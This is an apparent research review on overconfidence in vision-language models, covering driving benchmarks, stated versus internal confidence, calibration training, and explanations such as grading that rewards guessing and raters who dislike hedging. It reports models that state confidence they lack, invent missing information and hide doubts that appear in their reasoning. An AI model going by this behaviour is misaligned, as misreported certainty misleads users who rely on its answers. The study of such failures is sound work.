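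The clearest results come from 1,117 questions about objects, numbers and directions in street scenes. If nearly all of a model's calibration error comes from overconfidence, its average confidence is roughly its accuracy plus its ECE. The last column of the table uses this to estimate the confidence, which Mammen and colleagues do not report:

| Model | Accuracy, clean → glare | ECE, clean → glare | Estimated confidence, clean → glare |
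|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.1% → 29.5% | 0.495 → 0.634 | 92% → 93% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 38.0% → 29.8% | 0.547 → 0.633 | 93% → 93% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 44.5% → 37.2% | 0.295 → 0.404 | 74% → 78% |
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 50.0% → 45.1% | 0.191 → 0.219 | 69% → 67% |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 35.3% → 36.4% | 0.238 → 0.220 | 59% → 58% |

Glare lowered Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy by almost 13 points, but its confidence apparently stayed above 90%. Its Brier score of 0.475 supports this estimate, since a model with 42.1% accuracy and a constant confidence of 92% would score about 0.49. So when the image contained less usable evidence, the models made more errors, but their confidence barely fell.

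This is the closest the driving studies come to measuring the fault directly. However, Mammen and colleagues do not say how they obtained the confidence values used to calculate the ECE, so these may be token probabilities that a user would never see. Most of the questions are also about what the camera shows, and none of the results separate answers by horizon.

The AUROC uses a different uncertainty score, which accounts for how much the important parts of the image contributed to the answer. On questions from French driving theory tests with clean images, it ranged from 0.490 to 0.566, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. DriveFusionQA had both the lowest ECE there, 0.135, and the lowest AUROC. Its confidence was fairly close to its accuracy on average, but its uncertainty score did not help separate right answers from wrong ones.

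Training models specifically for driving did not reliably solve the problem. *AutoTrust*, an earlier benchmark (Xing, Hua and colleagues, 2024), reported that driving models handled uncertainty better than general ones. In Mammen and colleagues' results, the two driving models, Alpamayo and DriveFusionQA, have the lowest calibration errors on street scenes, but Alpamayo has the highest on the theory tests, at 0.240. A method that makes the model use the relevant parts of the image more raised Alpamayo's accuracy on those tests by 7.4 points but worsened its calibration.

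### From answers to cars on the road

All these results come from question answering, and none of the studies let a model steer a car. NVIDIA's Alpamayo can plan a car's path as well as answer questions, but Mammen and colleagues tested only its answers. Skill at one may not mean skill at the other, since a model could answer every question about a junction correctly and still brake too late. Some wrong answers may also matter little in driving. A car receives new images all the time, so it can correct a forecast of what will happen in twelve seconds before it has to act on it, and naming the wrong colour for a car that has yet to appear would do no harm.

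The studies therefore cannot show whether unwarranted confidence causes crashes, or how often. They are more relevant to a driver who asks an assistant about the road ahead. They also matter to engineers who, as Gangisetty and colleagues describe, want to use a model's explanations to inspect a driving system's decisions. If the model says the car braked because the road was wet, but the road was actually dry, the engineers will look for the fault in the wrong place.

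### How confidence should change with the horizon

A traffic forecast becomes less certain the further ahead it extends, because small errors grow and people make new decisions. If a viewer misjudges the speed of the car ahead by one metre per second, the error in its position is one metre after one second and twelve metres after twelve seconds. In that time the driver may also brake, turn off or change lanes.

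Suppose the car in front is silver, and the question is what colour the car in front will be t seconds from now. Each second there is a 5% chance that another car takes its place, and a quarter of all cars are silver. The chance that the car in front will be silver is then:

P(t) = 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.95^t

This gives a 96% probability of silver after 1 second, 86% after 4 seconds and 66% after 12 seconds. The probability eventually approaches 25%, the share of all cars that are silver. A model that remained 96% sure at 12 seconds would be overconfident by 30 points, even though "silver" would still be its best answer.

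Confidence should not always fall as the forecast period gets longer. A speed limit on a motorway may apply for many kilometres, so a forecast for 12 seconds ahead can be nearly as certain as one for 1 second. For some questions, confidence should fall at first and then rise. The chance that another car will have replaced the silver one is 5% after 1 second, 46% after 12 seconds and 95% after a minute. A model should therefore be fairly sure that the silver car will still be there after 1 second, unsure about 12 seconds, and fairly sure that it will be gone after a minute.

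None of these driving studies measures how confidence changes with the horizon, meaning how far ahead the model must predict. Chang and colleagues show that accuracy falls as the horizon grows from 1 to 12 seconds, but they recorded only the chosen options. Mammen and colleagues show that confidence can stay high when glare hides evidence, but not whether it stays high when models predict further ahead. Cespedes and colleagues asked for the probability of a crash, but only for the moments just after the clip. The first two results make it plausible that confidence falls too little as the horizon grows, although they come from different models and questions.

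FutureVQA would need only a small change to test this. Researchers could ask the same question about the same frame using clips that end 1, 4 and 12 seconds before it, and have the model give a probability for each of the four options. They would have to analyse questions about speed limits separately from questions about passing cars, because overconfidence about the cars and underconfidence about the signs could cancel out in the average.

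## Asking the model for a percentage of confidence

A user who doubts a forecast can ask the model how sure it is. A reply such as "about 85%" looks more exact than "probably", but it only helps if the model gives lower figures when it is more likely to be wrong. Researchers have mostly tested this on questions whose answers can be seen in the picture or worked out from it, such as maths problems with diagrams. Of the studies below, only *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (2026) deals with future events. The others suggest how reliable a percentage for a forecast might be, but they did not measure it.

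### Where the number comes from

Ding, Ni and Bi (2025), in *Do LVLMs Know What They Know?*, compared three sources of confidence: what the model states, the token probabilities of its answer, and the agreement among repeated answers. Other researchers train a probe on the hidden states to estimate whether the answer will be right. The methods need different things from the model:

| Method | What the researcher does | What it requires |
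|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Asks for a percentage | Text replies only |
| Token probabilities | Reads how probable each token of the answer was | Access to the probabilities |
| Agreement | Asks the same question repeatedly and counts matching replies | Many replies, and a way to tell which ones mean the same |
| Probe | Trains a classifier on the hidden states | The model's weights, and many questions with known answers |

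People using a chat window see only text, but programmers can get token probabilities for some commercial models. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (Dang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used them for GPT-4o. Measuring agreement between replies works with any chatbot but takes many extra replies. Ding and colleagues drew ten for every question.

### One forecast, several numbers

Suppose someone shows a model the woman on the staircase and asks what she will do. After the word "She", the model gives "stays" a probability of 40%, "leaves" 35%, and "walks" 25%. It always follows "walks" with "out". If it picks the most probable token each time, it answers "She stays."

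If "She" had a probability of nearly 100%, the average over the two words is 70%, but the probability of the whole reply is 40%. If the model instead samples its words in proportion to their probabilities, about six replies in ten will contradict the original answer by having the woman leave. The model may still output 90% when prompted for its percentage of confidence that she stays.

Offering fixed options removes the problem of phrasing. Dang and colleagues have the model answer with a single letter and compare only the probabilities of the letters on offer:

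confidence in option k = probability of letter k / sum of the probabilities of all the option letters

If "A" (she leaves) has a probability of 54% and "B" (she stays) has 36%, rescaling them to add up to 100% gives confidence values of 60% and 40%. The model now forecasts that she leaves, although the picture is the same. Dang and colleagues also ask the model to state a percentage for each option. These percentages need not add up to 100%, so a model could give 90% for leaving and 40% for staying.

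The token probabilities and the agreement describe how the model divides its probability among possible sentences. The model produces the stated percentage as text, in the same way as the forecast. So none of these figures is the chance that the woman stays.

### What models state about their own answers

Ding and colleagues turned each kind of confidence into a verdict on whether to trust the answer, and counted how often the verdict was right. For token probabilities and agreement, they set the cut-off using questions with known answers. The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older open model, on three sets of image questions:

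| Source of the verdict | Dyn-VQA | Visual7W | MMMU Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated with the answer | 53.4% | 41.4% | 25.1% |
| Token probabilities | 85.2% | 70.6% | 68.0% |
| Agreement among replies | 89.8% | 70.8% | 67.1% |
| Stated after a challenge | 90.0% | 58.0% | 67.8% |

The challenge was the sentence "I don't think your answer is right". LLaVA then withdrew all its answers, so the last row shows the score a user would get by trusting none of them. Token probabilities and agreement did practically no better than that on Dyn-VQA and MMMU Pro. They clearly helped to identify the right answers only on Visual7W, which tests basic understanding of photographs. With the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B, token probabilities beat stated confidence by 2 to 12 points, while agreement did worse than stated confidence on two of the three sets.

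The results also depended on when the model gave its confidence. On Dyn-VQA, Qwen2.5-VL was wrong but confident on 13.5% of the questions when it stated its confidence along with the answer, and on 67.1% when the researchers asked for it in a second message. The difference was smaller on Visual7W and absent on MMMU Pro. Users will often ask in a second message, after reading the forecast. LLaVA's behaviour suggests that if they also express doubt, the model may retract the forecast without any new evidence.

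The broadest test of stated percentages is by Xuan and colleagues, whose chess results already showed large calibration errors. They also used questions about educational videos, which covered what a video shows (perception), what it explains (comprehension) and how to apply it to a new problem (adaptation). Each cell gives accuracy, then ECE:

| Model | Perception | Comprehension | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
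| GPT-4.1 | 74.9%, 0.225 | 62.3%, 0.342 | 40.8%, 0.549 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 80.0%, 0.161 | 69.7%, 0.248 | 44.3%, 0.443 |
| o1 | 72.7%, 0.204 | 66.2%, 0.271 | 40.3%, 0.470 |
| o3 | 74.6%, 0.073 | 71.2%, 0.051 | 41.7%, 0.092 |

If GPT-4.1's expected calibration error (ECE) was all overconfidence, its average stated confidence was 97% on perception and 96% on adaptation, although its accuracy fell by 34 points. A model's average confidence can't differ from its accuracy by more than its ECE, so the average confidence of OpenAI's o3 must have been at least 67% on perception and at most 51% on adaptation. Its confidence was lower on adaptation, where it was less accurate, as a user would want.

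Xuan and colleagues credit o3's training to reason with images, but o3 and o4-mini were the only such models they tested, and OpenAI hasn't published the details of how either model works. The researchers also ran no experiments specifically on when things happen in a video. OpenAI's later GPT-5 models still named an outcome for most of the physics clips that left the outcome open, so a model that gives good percentages on lecture questions may not do so for events after the last frame.

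### Internal confidence that tracks errors

A model's token probabilities may indicate errors that its stated percentage does not. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, tested this on two open models of about two billion parameters, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM. Each model identified the dish in 100 food photographs from four options. Ferdous repeated the test with 18 degraded versions of each photograph, using six kinds of damage at three strengths, and collected 3,800 answers in total.

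Qwen2-VL's average stated confidence stayed between 87% and 90% in every condition. Its internal confidence, the average probability of the tokens in its answer, usually ranked right answers above wrong ones much better:

| Photographs | Wrong answers (of about 100) | AUROC, stated | AUROC, internal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 1 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Strong motion blur | 7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Very low resolution | 8 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
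| 30% brightness | 8 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Strong glare | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| 15% brightness | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The first row is weaker evidence than it looks because its AUROC depends on a single wrong answer. The next four rows are based on 7 to 13 errors each and all agree in direction, which makes the finding credible for this model. Results for SmolVLM were more mixed, with internal AUROC between 0.54 and 0.96. SmolVLM rarely gave a percentage, and only one of five trial attempts produced a usable number.

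The last row is the most relevant to unseen events. At 15% brightness, with added noise, Qwen2-VL did no better than guessing. Its stated confidence fell by only 3 points and its internal confidence by 6, and neither helped much in identifying which answers were right. Internal confidence lost its advantage when the photograph no longer contained the evidence. A frame also lacks the evidence to answer a question about the future, but it may be clear, so the comparison is only suggestive.

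Ferdous also tried to correct the percentages with temperature scaling, which stretches or compresses a model's confidence values by one fixed rule. He fitted the rule on undamaged photographs, where the model was nearly always right, so the rule raised the values, turning 87% into about 98%. This nearly eliminated the calibration error on most photographs but raised it from 0.650 to 0.756 on the darkest ones. A correction fitted on questions that can be answered from the picture could worsen the calibration of forecasts in the same way.

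Dang and colleagues combine token probabilities with the percentages that models state. They tested seven models on six sets of multiple-choice questions and found that the two signals often diverged. Their formula estimates the chance that an answer is right from both signals and how closely they agree. It then shifts all the estimates so that their average equals the share of correct answers. They report lower calibration error than with either signal alone. Using this method for forecasts would require a record of earlier forecasts and their outcomes, from scenes about as predictable as the new ones.

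### Separate scores for seeing and reasoning

From a single percentage, the user can't tell whether the uncertainty is about what the picture shows or about the conclusion drawn from it. Xuan and colleagues prompted the model to describe the picture and rate its confidence in the description, then give an answer with a second confidence rating. On a mix of maths, science, algorithm and game problems, this lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of Qwen2.5-VL 72B from 0.431 to 0.365.

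Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, train models to do something similar. The model writes a description of the picture and then its reasoning, and scores each from 0 to 10. After dividing the scores by ten, the method combines them with a harmonic mean:

total = 2 × seeing × reasoning / (seeing + reasoning)

The harmonic mean stays closer to the lower score than an ordinary average does. In the photograph of the chessboard, the white queen has three equally good squares to escape to, and the model might name one of them. It would give seeing a score of 1.0 because it can see every piece, and reasoning a score of 0.3 because it has about one chance in three of naming the right square. The harmonic mean is then 0.6/1.3, or 46%, while an ordinary average would be 65%.

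The total is correctly lower, but 46% is still too high for a guess that is right one time in three. If the prediction is right only when both the reading of the board and the inference are right, the total should be the product of the two scores, which is 30%. When the model reads the board perfectly, the harmonic mean is always higher than the reasoning score unless that score is 0 or 1. To reach a total of 33%, the model would have to score its reasoning 0.2. Training can teach it to do this because the reward includes a Brier penalty on the total, but the reasoning score would then no longer measure the model's confidence in its reasoning.

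The seeing score has its own training target. Xiao and colleagues hide 80% of the picture and measure how much the probabilities of the words in the description change. The target is high if these probabilities change a lot and the model was sure of its words when it had the full picture. The reasoning score has no such target and is trained only through the total, even though it is the score that has to be low when the frame is clear but the future is uncertain.

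Training on 12,000 problems lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of Qwen3-VL-4B from 0.421 to 0.098, averaged over 13 sets of maths, logic and general questions. Part of this improvement came from better answers, as accuracy rose from 51.6% to 72.7%. If the original error was all overconfidence, the higher accuracy would have produced about two thirds of the reduction even with the same confidence percentages. Splitting the confidence score in two made almost no difference by itself. RLCR, an earlier method that trains a single percentage, had an ECE of 0.167, and splitting the score without a training target for the seeing part gave 0.164.

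Xiao and colleagues also removed the pictures from a set of maths problems, which made them visually unanswerable. The average confidence was:

| Model | With the picture | Without the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, untrained | 92.6% | 69.8% |
| RLCR | 93.7% | 53.2% |
| VL-Calibration | 83.4% | 21.8% |

This is a large improvement, but a missing picture is a problem of seeing, which the method trains directly. With the queen's next move, everything is in view but the inference is weak. The trained model can give a high seeing score and a low reasoning score together, since its reasoning score ranged from 0.1 to 1.0 when its seeing score was between 0.8 and 0.9. Xiao and colleagues did not test whether it would give a low reasoning score to a question about what happens next.

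### Whether the percentage depends on the reasoning

A model could achieve a low calibration error by stating its usual success rate for each kind of problem, without first checking its reasoning. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) looked for this behavior in the models trained by Xiao and colleagues and in the original models before that training.

One experiment changed only the description, the reasoning or the answer in a model's reply, then had the model state its confidence again. With the untrained 4B model, changing the description left the spread of confidence nearly the same in about 40% of cases. After VL-Calibration training, that share rose to between 82% and 90%. Changing the answer had little effect in 58% to 72% of cases before training and in 78% to 89% after it.

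They also hid the model's reasoning from it when it stated its confidence. The second column below shows how much higher the confidence was when the model could read its reasoning. The third shows how much it fell, on average, when the researchers put a single error into the description, the reasoning or the answer:

| Model | ECE | Effect of reading its reasoning | Effect of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
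| Qwen3-VL-4B, untrained | 0.432 | +4.3 points | 5.9 points |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, VL-Calibration | 0.116 | −1.2 points | 5.3 points |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, untrained | 0.402 | +7.9 points | 8.4 points |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, VL-Calibration | 0.081 | −1.8 points | 6.5 points |

The trained 4B model wrote phrases expressing doubt, such as "let me recheck", in 57.2% of its replies, but its confidence did not drop systematically after them.

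Some of this insensitivity may be reasonable. The model still has the picture when someone replaces its description with a false one, so it could be right to ignore the text. It can also reasonably judge a problem's difficulty from the problem itself. The differences before and after training are also small compared with the drop in calibration error. A percentage that hardly changes when the answer changes is harder to justify. A model that gives both "she leaves" and "she stays" an 80% chance is rating the question rather than the forecast, since the two can't both be that likely.

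Most of these problems were mathematical, and none was about the future. If the result carries over to forecasts, a trained model might give a low percentage to every question containing "will", whether or not there is a suitcase in the picture. The user then couldn't use the percentages to identify which forecasts are based on good clues.

In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) tested four models on three sets of questions. They found that slight, deliberate changes to an image could reverse the confidence ranking without changing any answer, so that wrong answers scored higher than right ones. The result shows that the same answer can come with very different internal confidence, although ordinary photographs contain no such deliberate changes and the questions were not about future events.

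### Comparing the picture with a black image

If a model's hidden states are similar with and without the picture, its answer probably comes from patterns learned in training rather than from the picture. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded or Guessing?*, use this idea in a method called blind-image contrastive ranking. They give the model each question twice, once with the picture and once with a black image of the same size, and record the hidden state just before the answer begins. They then train a probe to estimate from the hidden state whether the answer will be right.

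The training penalises the probe for errors in the usual way and adds a second penalty for questions that the model answered correctly:

penalty = max(0, margin − (confidence with picture − confidence with black image))

With a margin of 0.2, a probe that gives 0.80 with the picture and 0.70 with the black image has a penalty of 0.10. If it gives 0.80 and 0.50, there is no penalty. The black image is necessary only during training, so afterward the method needs a single pass with the real picture.

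The researchers trained probes for five open models on 20,000 questions about photographs and tested them on about 30,500 questions, including medical images and financial charts. These are the averages for the five models:

| Method | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to rate its answer | 0.275 | 0.66 |
| Probe without black images | 0.093 | 0.77 |
| Probe with black images | 0.071 | 0.79 |

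Using a probe accounts for most of the gain over asking the model for its confidence, and the black images add a little more. The method requires the model's weights, so it cannot work with a commercial chatbot that returns only replies. Khanmohammadi and colleagues did not test video or future events.

For forecasts, the idea has the same limit that Kim and colleagues found with covered objects, which is that an answer can depend on the picture even when the picture is not enough to justify it. When Mammen and colleagues tried a similar score on driving theory questions, it did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. A probe trained on forecasts with recorded outcomes might learn how reliable a clue a suitcase is, but nobody in these studies trained one.

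### Warnings before a robot gets into trouble

*Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* concerns future events. Models judge from 25 robot recordings whether a situation is safe or potentially unsafe. The study compares the models' confidence with how often they are right. It also measures how early the warning comes, which matters because a correct forecast can still be too late to help.

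Besides ECE, the study uses maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in one bin. Suppose a model makes 90 judgements at 70% confidence and gets 63 right, so it is perfectly calibrated on those. It makes ten more at 95% and gets four right. The ECE is 0.055, which looks good, but the maximum calibration error is 0.55. If all ten of those judgements were "safe", six would be dangerous mistakes that barely affect the ECE.

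Neither measure distinguishes a false "safe" from a false alarm, although the study treats a confident "safe" in an unsafe situation as the more serious error. The maximum is also sensitive to chance when a bin contains few answers. This is a concern with only 25 recordings, because repeated judgements of the same recording are not independent.

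## Which explanations of the confidence fit the cases

Most studies of unwarranted certainty measure how common it is without establishing its cause. Five explanations are worth testing. Developers may grade models in a way that rewards guessing. The training examples may contain almost no hedged guesses. Human raters, or the reward models that imitate them, may prefer confident answers. The model may predict an outcome from patterns learned in text rather than from the image. The question may presuppose that an answer exists. Several of these explanations can be true at once because they concern different stages, from the first training on text to the user's prompt.

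The evidence on grading and on raters comes from text-only tests. It can show that a mechanism exists in language models, but not that the mechanism makes a VLM say without hedging that the woman on the staircase will leave.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the best-known explanation. They argue that a model fitted to text will produce plausible falsehoods even if the text contains none, because some facts follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but developers optimise for tests that give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing is the better policy whenever it has any chance of being right. Of the ten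 popular benchmarks Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit.

Take the chessboard on which the white queen has three equally good squares. Naming one of them earns a third of a point on average, and admitting ignorance earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the prompt and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the answer has a chance p of being right, then:

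expected score = p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

The expected score is above zero only when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 points at 0.9. At t = 0.5, naming a square for the queen has an expected score of 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, so abstaining is better. At t = 0.25, the penalty is a third of a point and the expected score of the guess is 1/9.

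The arithmetic is right, and it explains why a model names a square instead of abstaining, but not why the model leaves out "probably". A grader who checks only the square gives hedged and unhedged answers the same score. Kalai and colleagues mention hedging as another way to signal uncertainty, but their formal result concerns abstention.

If models took the scoring into account when answering, they would abstain more when the prompt set a harsher penalty for wrong answers. In text-only tests, they mostly do not. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models kept answering almost every question even when the penalties made widespread abstention the best policy. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) put short factual questions to twelve versions of four small open models. At a confidence threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply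 to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line included, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. The threshold still made hardly any difference when Moon gave the models the probability that their answer was right, so lacking that information can't be the whole reason. Frontier models may respond somewhat better. Moon cites a later study by Kalai and colleagues in which four of them abstained more as the threshold rose, although at 75% and 90% they would have scored higher by never answering.

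These results count against the idea that models calculate their expected score when they answer. They don't refute the explanation, since a habit acquired in training could survive a changed prompt. A better test would change the grading during training. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) describes an equivalent rule that researchers can use for this, with 1 − t points for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and zero for abstaining. It also points out that such a rule gives a model an incentive to abstain but doesn't ensure that the model can estimate its chance of being right. For unseen events, researchers could train two copies of a VLM on the same forecasts, one with a penalty for wrong answers and one without. If both copies then named outcomes equally often, that would be strong evidence against the explanation.

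### Training examples without hedged guesses

A model that learns by imitation will rarely give a kind of reply missing from its examples. If a lack of hedged examples causes the confidence, adding a few should make the model hedge where clues exist, with no change to its vision. The explanation would fail if the model kept answering as before or started hedging about everything.

The fine-tuning experiment by Zhang and colleagues on everyday videos passed this test. Training the model to guess made it hedge without changing how it encodes images. The trained model guessed on 47.8% of the guessable questions but only 9.2% of the unanswerable ones. Of its 173 correct guesses, 81 replaced refusals and 85 replaced definite answers, so it had learned more than to put "probably" in front of its old answers.

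However, a remedy can work without revealing the cause. Aspirin lowers a fever, but a lack of aspirin doesn't cause one. Counting the hedged forecasts in a model's training data would give more direct evidence. The developers of Moon's four models have published their later training data, so someone could do this for text, but none of these studies did.

Training examples can also teach a model to respond to the prompt instead of the evidence. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B, an open text model, to answer only when its estimated chance of being right exceeded a stated threshold. At a 75% threshold, which was not used in training, it answered about 1% of the questions. When the prompt also said "Keep your reply to a few words", it answered 93% to 94%.

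### Raters who dislike doubt

After imitation training, developers often train a model on human preferences. People compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict which one they choose, and the language model learns to write replies that earn a high reward. If this stage causes the confident tone, reward models should score a reply lower when it contains a hedge, and models should hedge less after this stage than before it.

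The first prediction holds in text. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, gave an open reward model questions about capital cities, each followed by the opening words of a reply. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, emphatic openings such as "I'm certain it's" scored 0.82, and hedges such as "I think it's" scored −1.86. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) attached different confidence scores to identical replies. The reward models consistently rated a reply higher when its attached confidence score was higher, even if the original comparison had rejected that reply. This could help explain why models so often report confidence near 90%.

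The human preference data used to train reward models show a weaker form of the same bias. Zhou and colleagues found hedges in 5.02% of the replies that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Emphatic expressions were also slightly more common in rejected replies, so the raters seem to have disliked doubt more than they liked emphasis. Some of the hedged replies probably deserved rejection, because doubting a well-known fact doesn't help. The bias would do harm if a model learned from it to avoid hedging on questions about the future too.

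Readers also treat a plain statement as a confident one. In another of Zhou and colleagues' experiments, 25 people saw a trivia question and only the first words of a chatbot's answer, then chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on plain openings about 90% of the time, as often as on emphatic ones, but looked the answer up after about 90% of hedged ones. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* extends the finding beyond English. A user who reads "She will leave" will therefore probably take it as certain unless the context makes clear it is a guess.

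The second prediction has mixed support. In the GPT-3 family, Zhou and colleagues found that the original model and the version trained on examples used more hedges than emphatic expressions, while the version trained on human feedback did the opposite. Moon found that preference training raised overconfidence on multiple-choice questions by 9.3 points, with accuracy nearly unchanged. But Moon measured overconfidence by comparing accuracy with the model's internal confidence, which the user doesn't see.

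In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested the open text model Tülu 3 at successive stages of its training. Abstention, which they define to include expressing uncertainty, tended to increase on most kinds of question during both imitation and preference training. Preference training can therefore make a model's probabilities more extreme without making it abstain less.

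A researcher could test this explanation on pictures by having a reward model score two answers about the staircase frame, "She will leave" and "She will probably leave". If the confident and hedged answers scored equally over many such pairs, that would count against the explanation.

### Outcomes supplied by habit

A model's training text includes many descriptions of people with suitcases leaving, so it can name an outcome with little help from the picture. If the answer came entirely from patterns in that text, removing the picture would not change it.

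The models tested by Zhang and colleagues use the video when it contains the answer. On answerable questions about everyday videos, removing the video lowered their accuracy from 83.4–97.7% to 23.8–42.2%. Zhang and colleagues also picked out 178 questions that no model answered correctly without the video. With it, the models got 75.3% to 97.2% of these right. When the answer isn't visible, models seem to answer from habit, as when driving models gave advice about hazards without being shown an image.

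This explanation accounts better for which outcome a model names than for how certain it sounds. The text that models learn from contains plenty of doubt, and the original GPT-3, which had learned only from such text, favoured hedges over emphasis, so the certainty must come at least partly from elsewhere.

### Questions that presuppose an answer

The question "Where did the ball end up?" implies that the clip shows where. If this implication makes the model confident, rewording the question to remove it should make the model less confident about the same clip.

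The results from He and Chen's photographs fit this prediction. Models rarely abstained when given an unanswerable question, but usually classified it as unanswerable when asked whether it could be answered. The second prompt also makes "no" an acceptable answer, so the comparison does not separate that effect from the predicted one.

Zhang and colleagues' comparison of "why" questions with other questions reduces this problem because the models had permission to refuse both kinds. "Why" questions presuppose that there is a reason to be found, and on the first-person videos every model refused unanswerable ones less often than other unanswerable questions, by 3 to 61 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues also rewrote answerable questions to presuppose an event that the clip did not show, with openings such as "After the lamp goes out". Under the plain prompt, the five models tested accepted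 the false premise in 19.1% to 46.7% of cases. Offering a refusal lowered the rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash from 40.7% to 13.1%, but left GPT-6.1 Terra at 46.2% and raised Qwen3-VL-2B from 37.5% to 71.0%.

Models don't accept every presupposition. On the physics clips, they often objected to a question about the weight of a colour. They are most likely to accept premises that could easily be true, and most questions about what happens next have such a premise.

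### What reasoning training adds

AbstentionBench contains more than 35,000 text questions that a model should not answer definitively, such as puzzles with missing facts and questions based on false premises. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two models trained to reason step by step against the models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They abstained less even on math problems from which the researchers had deleted necessary information, and they often made up what was missing. For one of the two, s1.1, a larger reasoning budget improved accuracy but left abstention unchanged or made it worse. The reasoning often included doubts that were missing from the final answer.

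Tülu 3 abstained less often after its last stage of training, which rewards answers that a program can verify and involves no human raters. This fits the grading explanation better than the one about raters. But s1.1 and the other reasoning model, a version of DeepSeek R1, learned by imitating written reasoning, not from such a reward. Examples that always end in a definite answer may also make a model abstain less often.

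A follow-up, *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), reports that reasoning models register internally that a problem can't be solved and still fail to abstain. With images, the effect of reasoning varies. On the physics clips, it helped one model, but the reasoning version of another abstained less. On everyday videos, the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B refused 89.2% of the questions about black clips under the plain prompt, while the ordinary version refused 2.5%. The difference was much smaller for unanswerable questions about real scenes.

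### The explanations side by side

| Explanation | Cases it fits | What it leaves unexplained | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading rewards guessing | Models name an outcome for physics clips that stop too early | Why they leave out "probably", which such grading need not penalise | Text only |
| Hedged guesses missing from training | Everyday videos, where 147 new targets produced hedges | Why models seldom use "I don't know" unprompted, although they can produce it | Video, but indirect |
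| Raters dislike doubt | Flat forecasts; stated confidence near 90% | Why models invent observations to support a forecast | Text only |
| Habits from text | Driving advice without an image; the usual number of chess pieces; the garbage truck expected to collect rubbish | Why the tone is certain | Images and video |
| Question presupposes an answer | Photographs and "why" questions about videos | Why models state false details about a scene in full view | Images and video |

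No single row accounts for everything. The most plausible combination is that habit and visible clues suggest the outcome, the question prompts the model to name it, and later training determines whether the model expresses doubt. The role of later training is the least certain for VLMs, because none of these studies tested the same VLM on questions about unseen events both before and after preference training.

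### What changes the behaviour

Permission to abstain has the largest effect of anything a user can do. It raised abstention on the physics clips, on the everyday videos and in Moon's text tests. But models often respond by refusing large numbers of questions. Moon's models abstained on 91% of the questions, although they were right on 35% to 61% when forced to answer. On the everyday videos, permission to guess produced far fewer hedges than refusals in most models.

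Taking the image away makes a model less accurate but doesn't reliably make its answers less definite. When Zhang and colleagues withheld the video and didn't give models permission to refuse, most models still answered most of the unanswerable questions. The three open models in the follow-up tests refused every one of these questions when given permission. Permission to refuse therefore matters more than the missing evidence, at least when all the evidence is missing.

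Larger models often find better answers, but they are not much better at showing how well the evidence supports them. Kirichenko and colleagues found almost no difference in abstention between Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. In the Qwen3-VL family, going from 2 billion to 32 billion parameters raised the share of guessable video questions answered with supported content from 68.5% to 80.6%. But when a guess was available, the middle-sized model hedged correctly less often than the smallest, and even the largest did so on only about a fifth of these questions.

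Only new training targets got a model that almost never hedged to hedge often and in the right places. But badly chosen targets make a model worse, as happened with the refusal training on the same videos.

### An unexpressed signal or an untaught response

*TRAPSBench* and the study by Zhang and colleagues seem to disagree about the cause of the confidence. *TRAPSBench* concludes that models have an internal signal that evidence is missing but fail to express it, and that the fix probably belongs at the output stage. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models lack training in the right response.

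Both explanations can be right, because they mostly concern different responses. The physics clips call for abstention, and the probes compared clips that settle the question with clips that don't. The everyday videos also call for hedged guesses. Both studies examined Qwen3-VL-8B closely. When it was allowed to answer, hedge or refuse, it refused most of the unanswerable video questions but almost never hedged correctly on the guessable ones. The model could already refuse but seldom did so without permission. Even with permission, it hardly ever made hedged guesses until it was trained to.

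A model may also have a signal before it learns how to respond to it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that Qwen3-VL-8B already distinguished partial clues from none, in which case the training only had to teach it how to respond. The *TRAPSBench* probes can't confirm this because the benchmark has no guessable category, and the training may instead have created the distinction.

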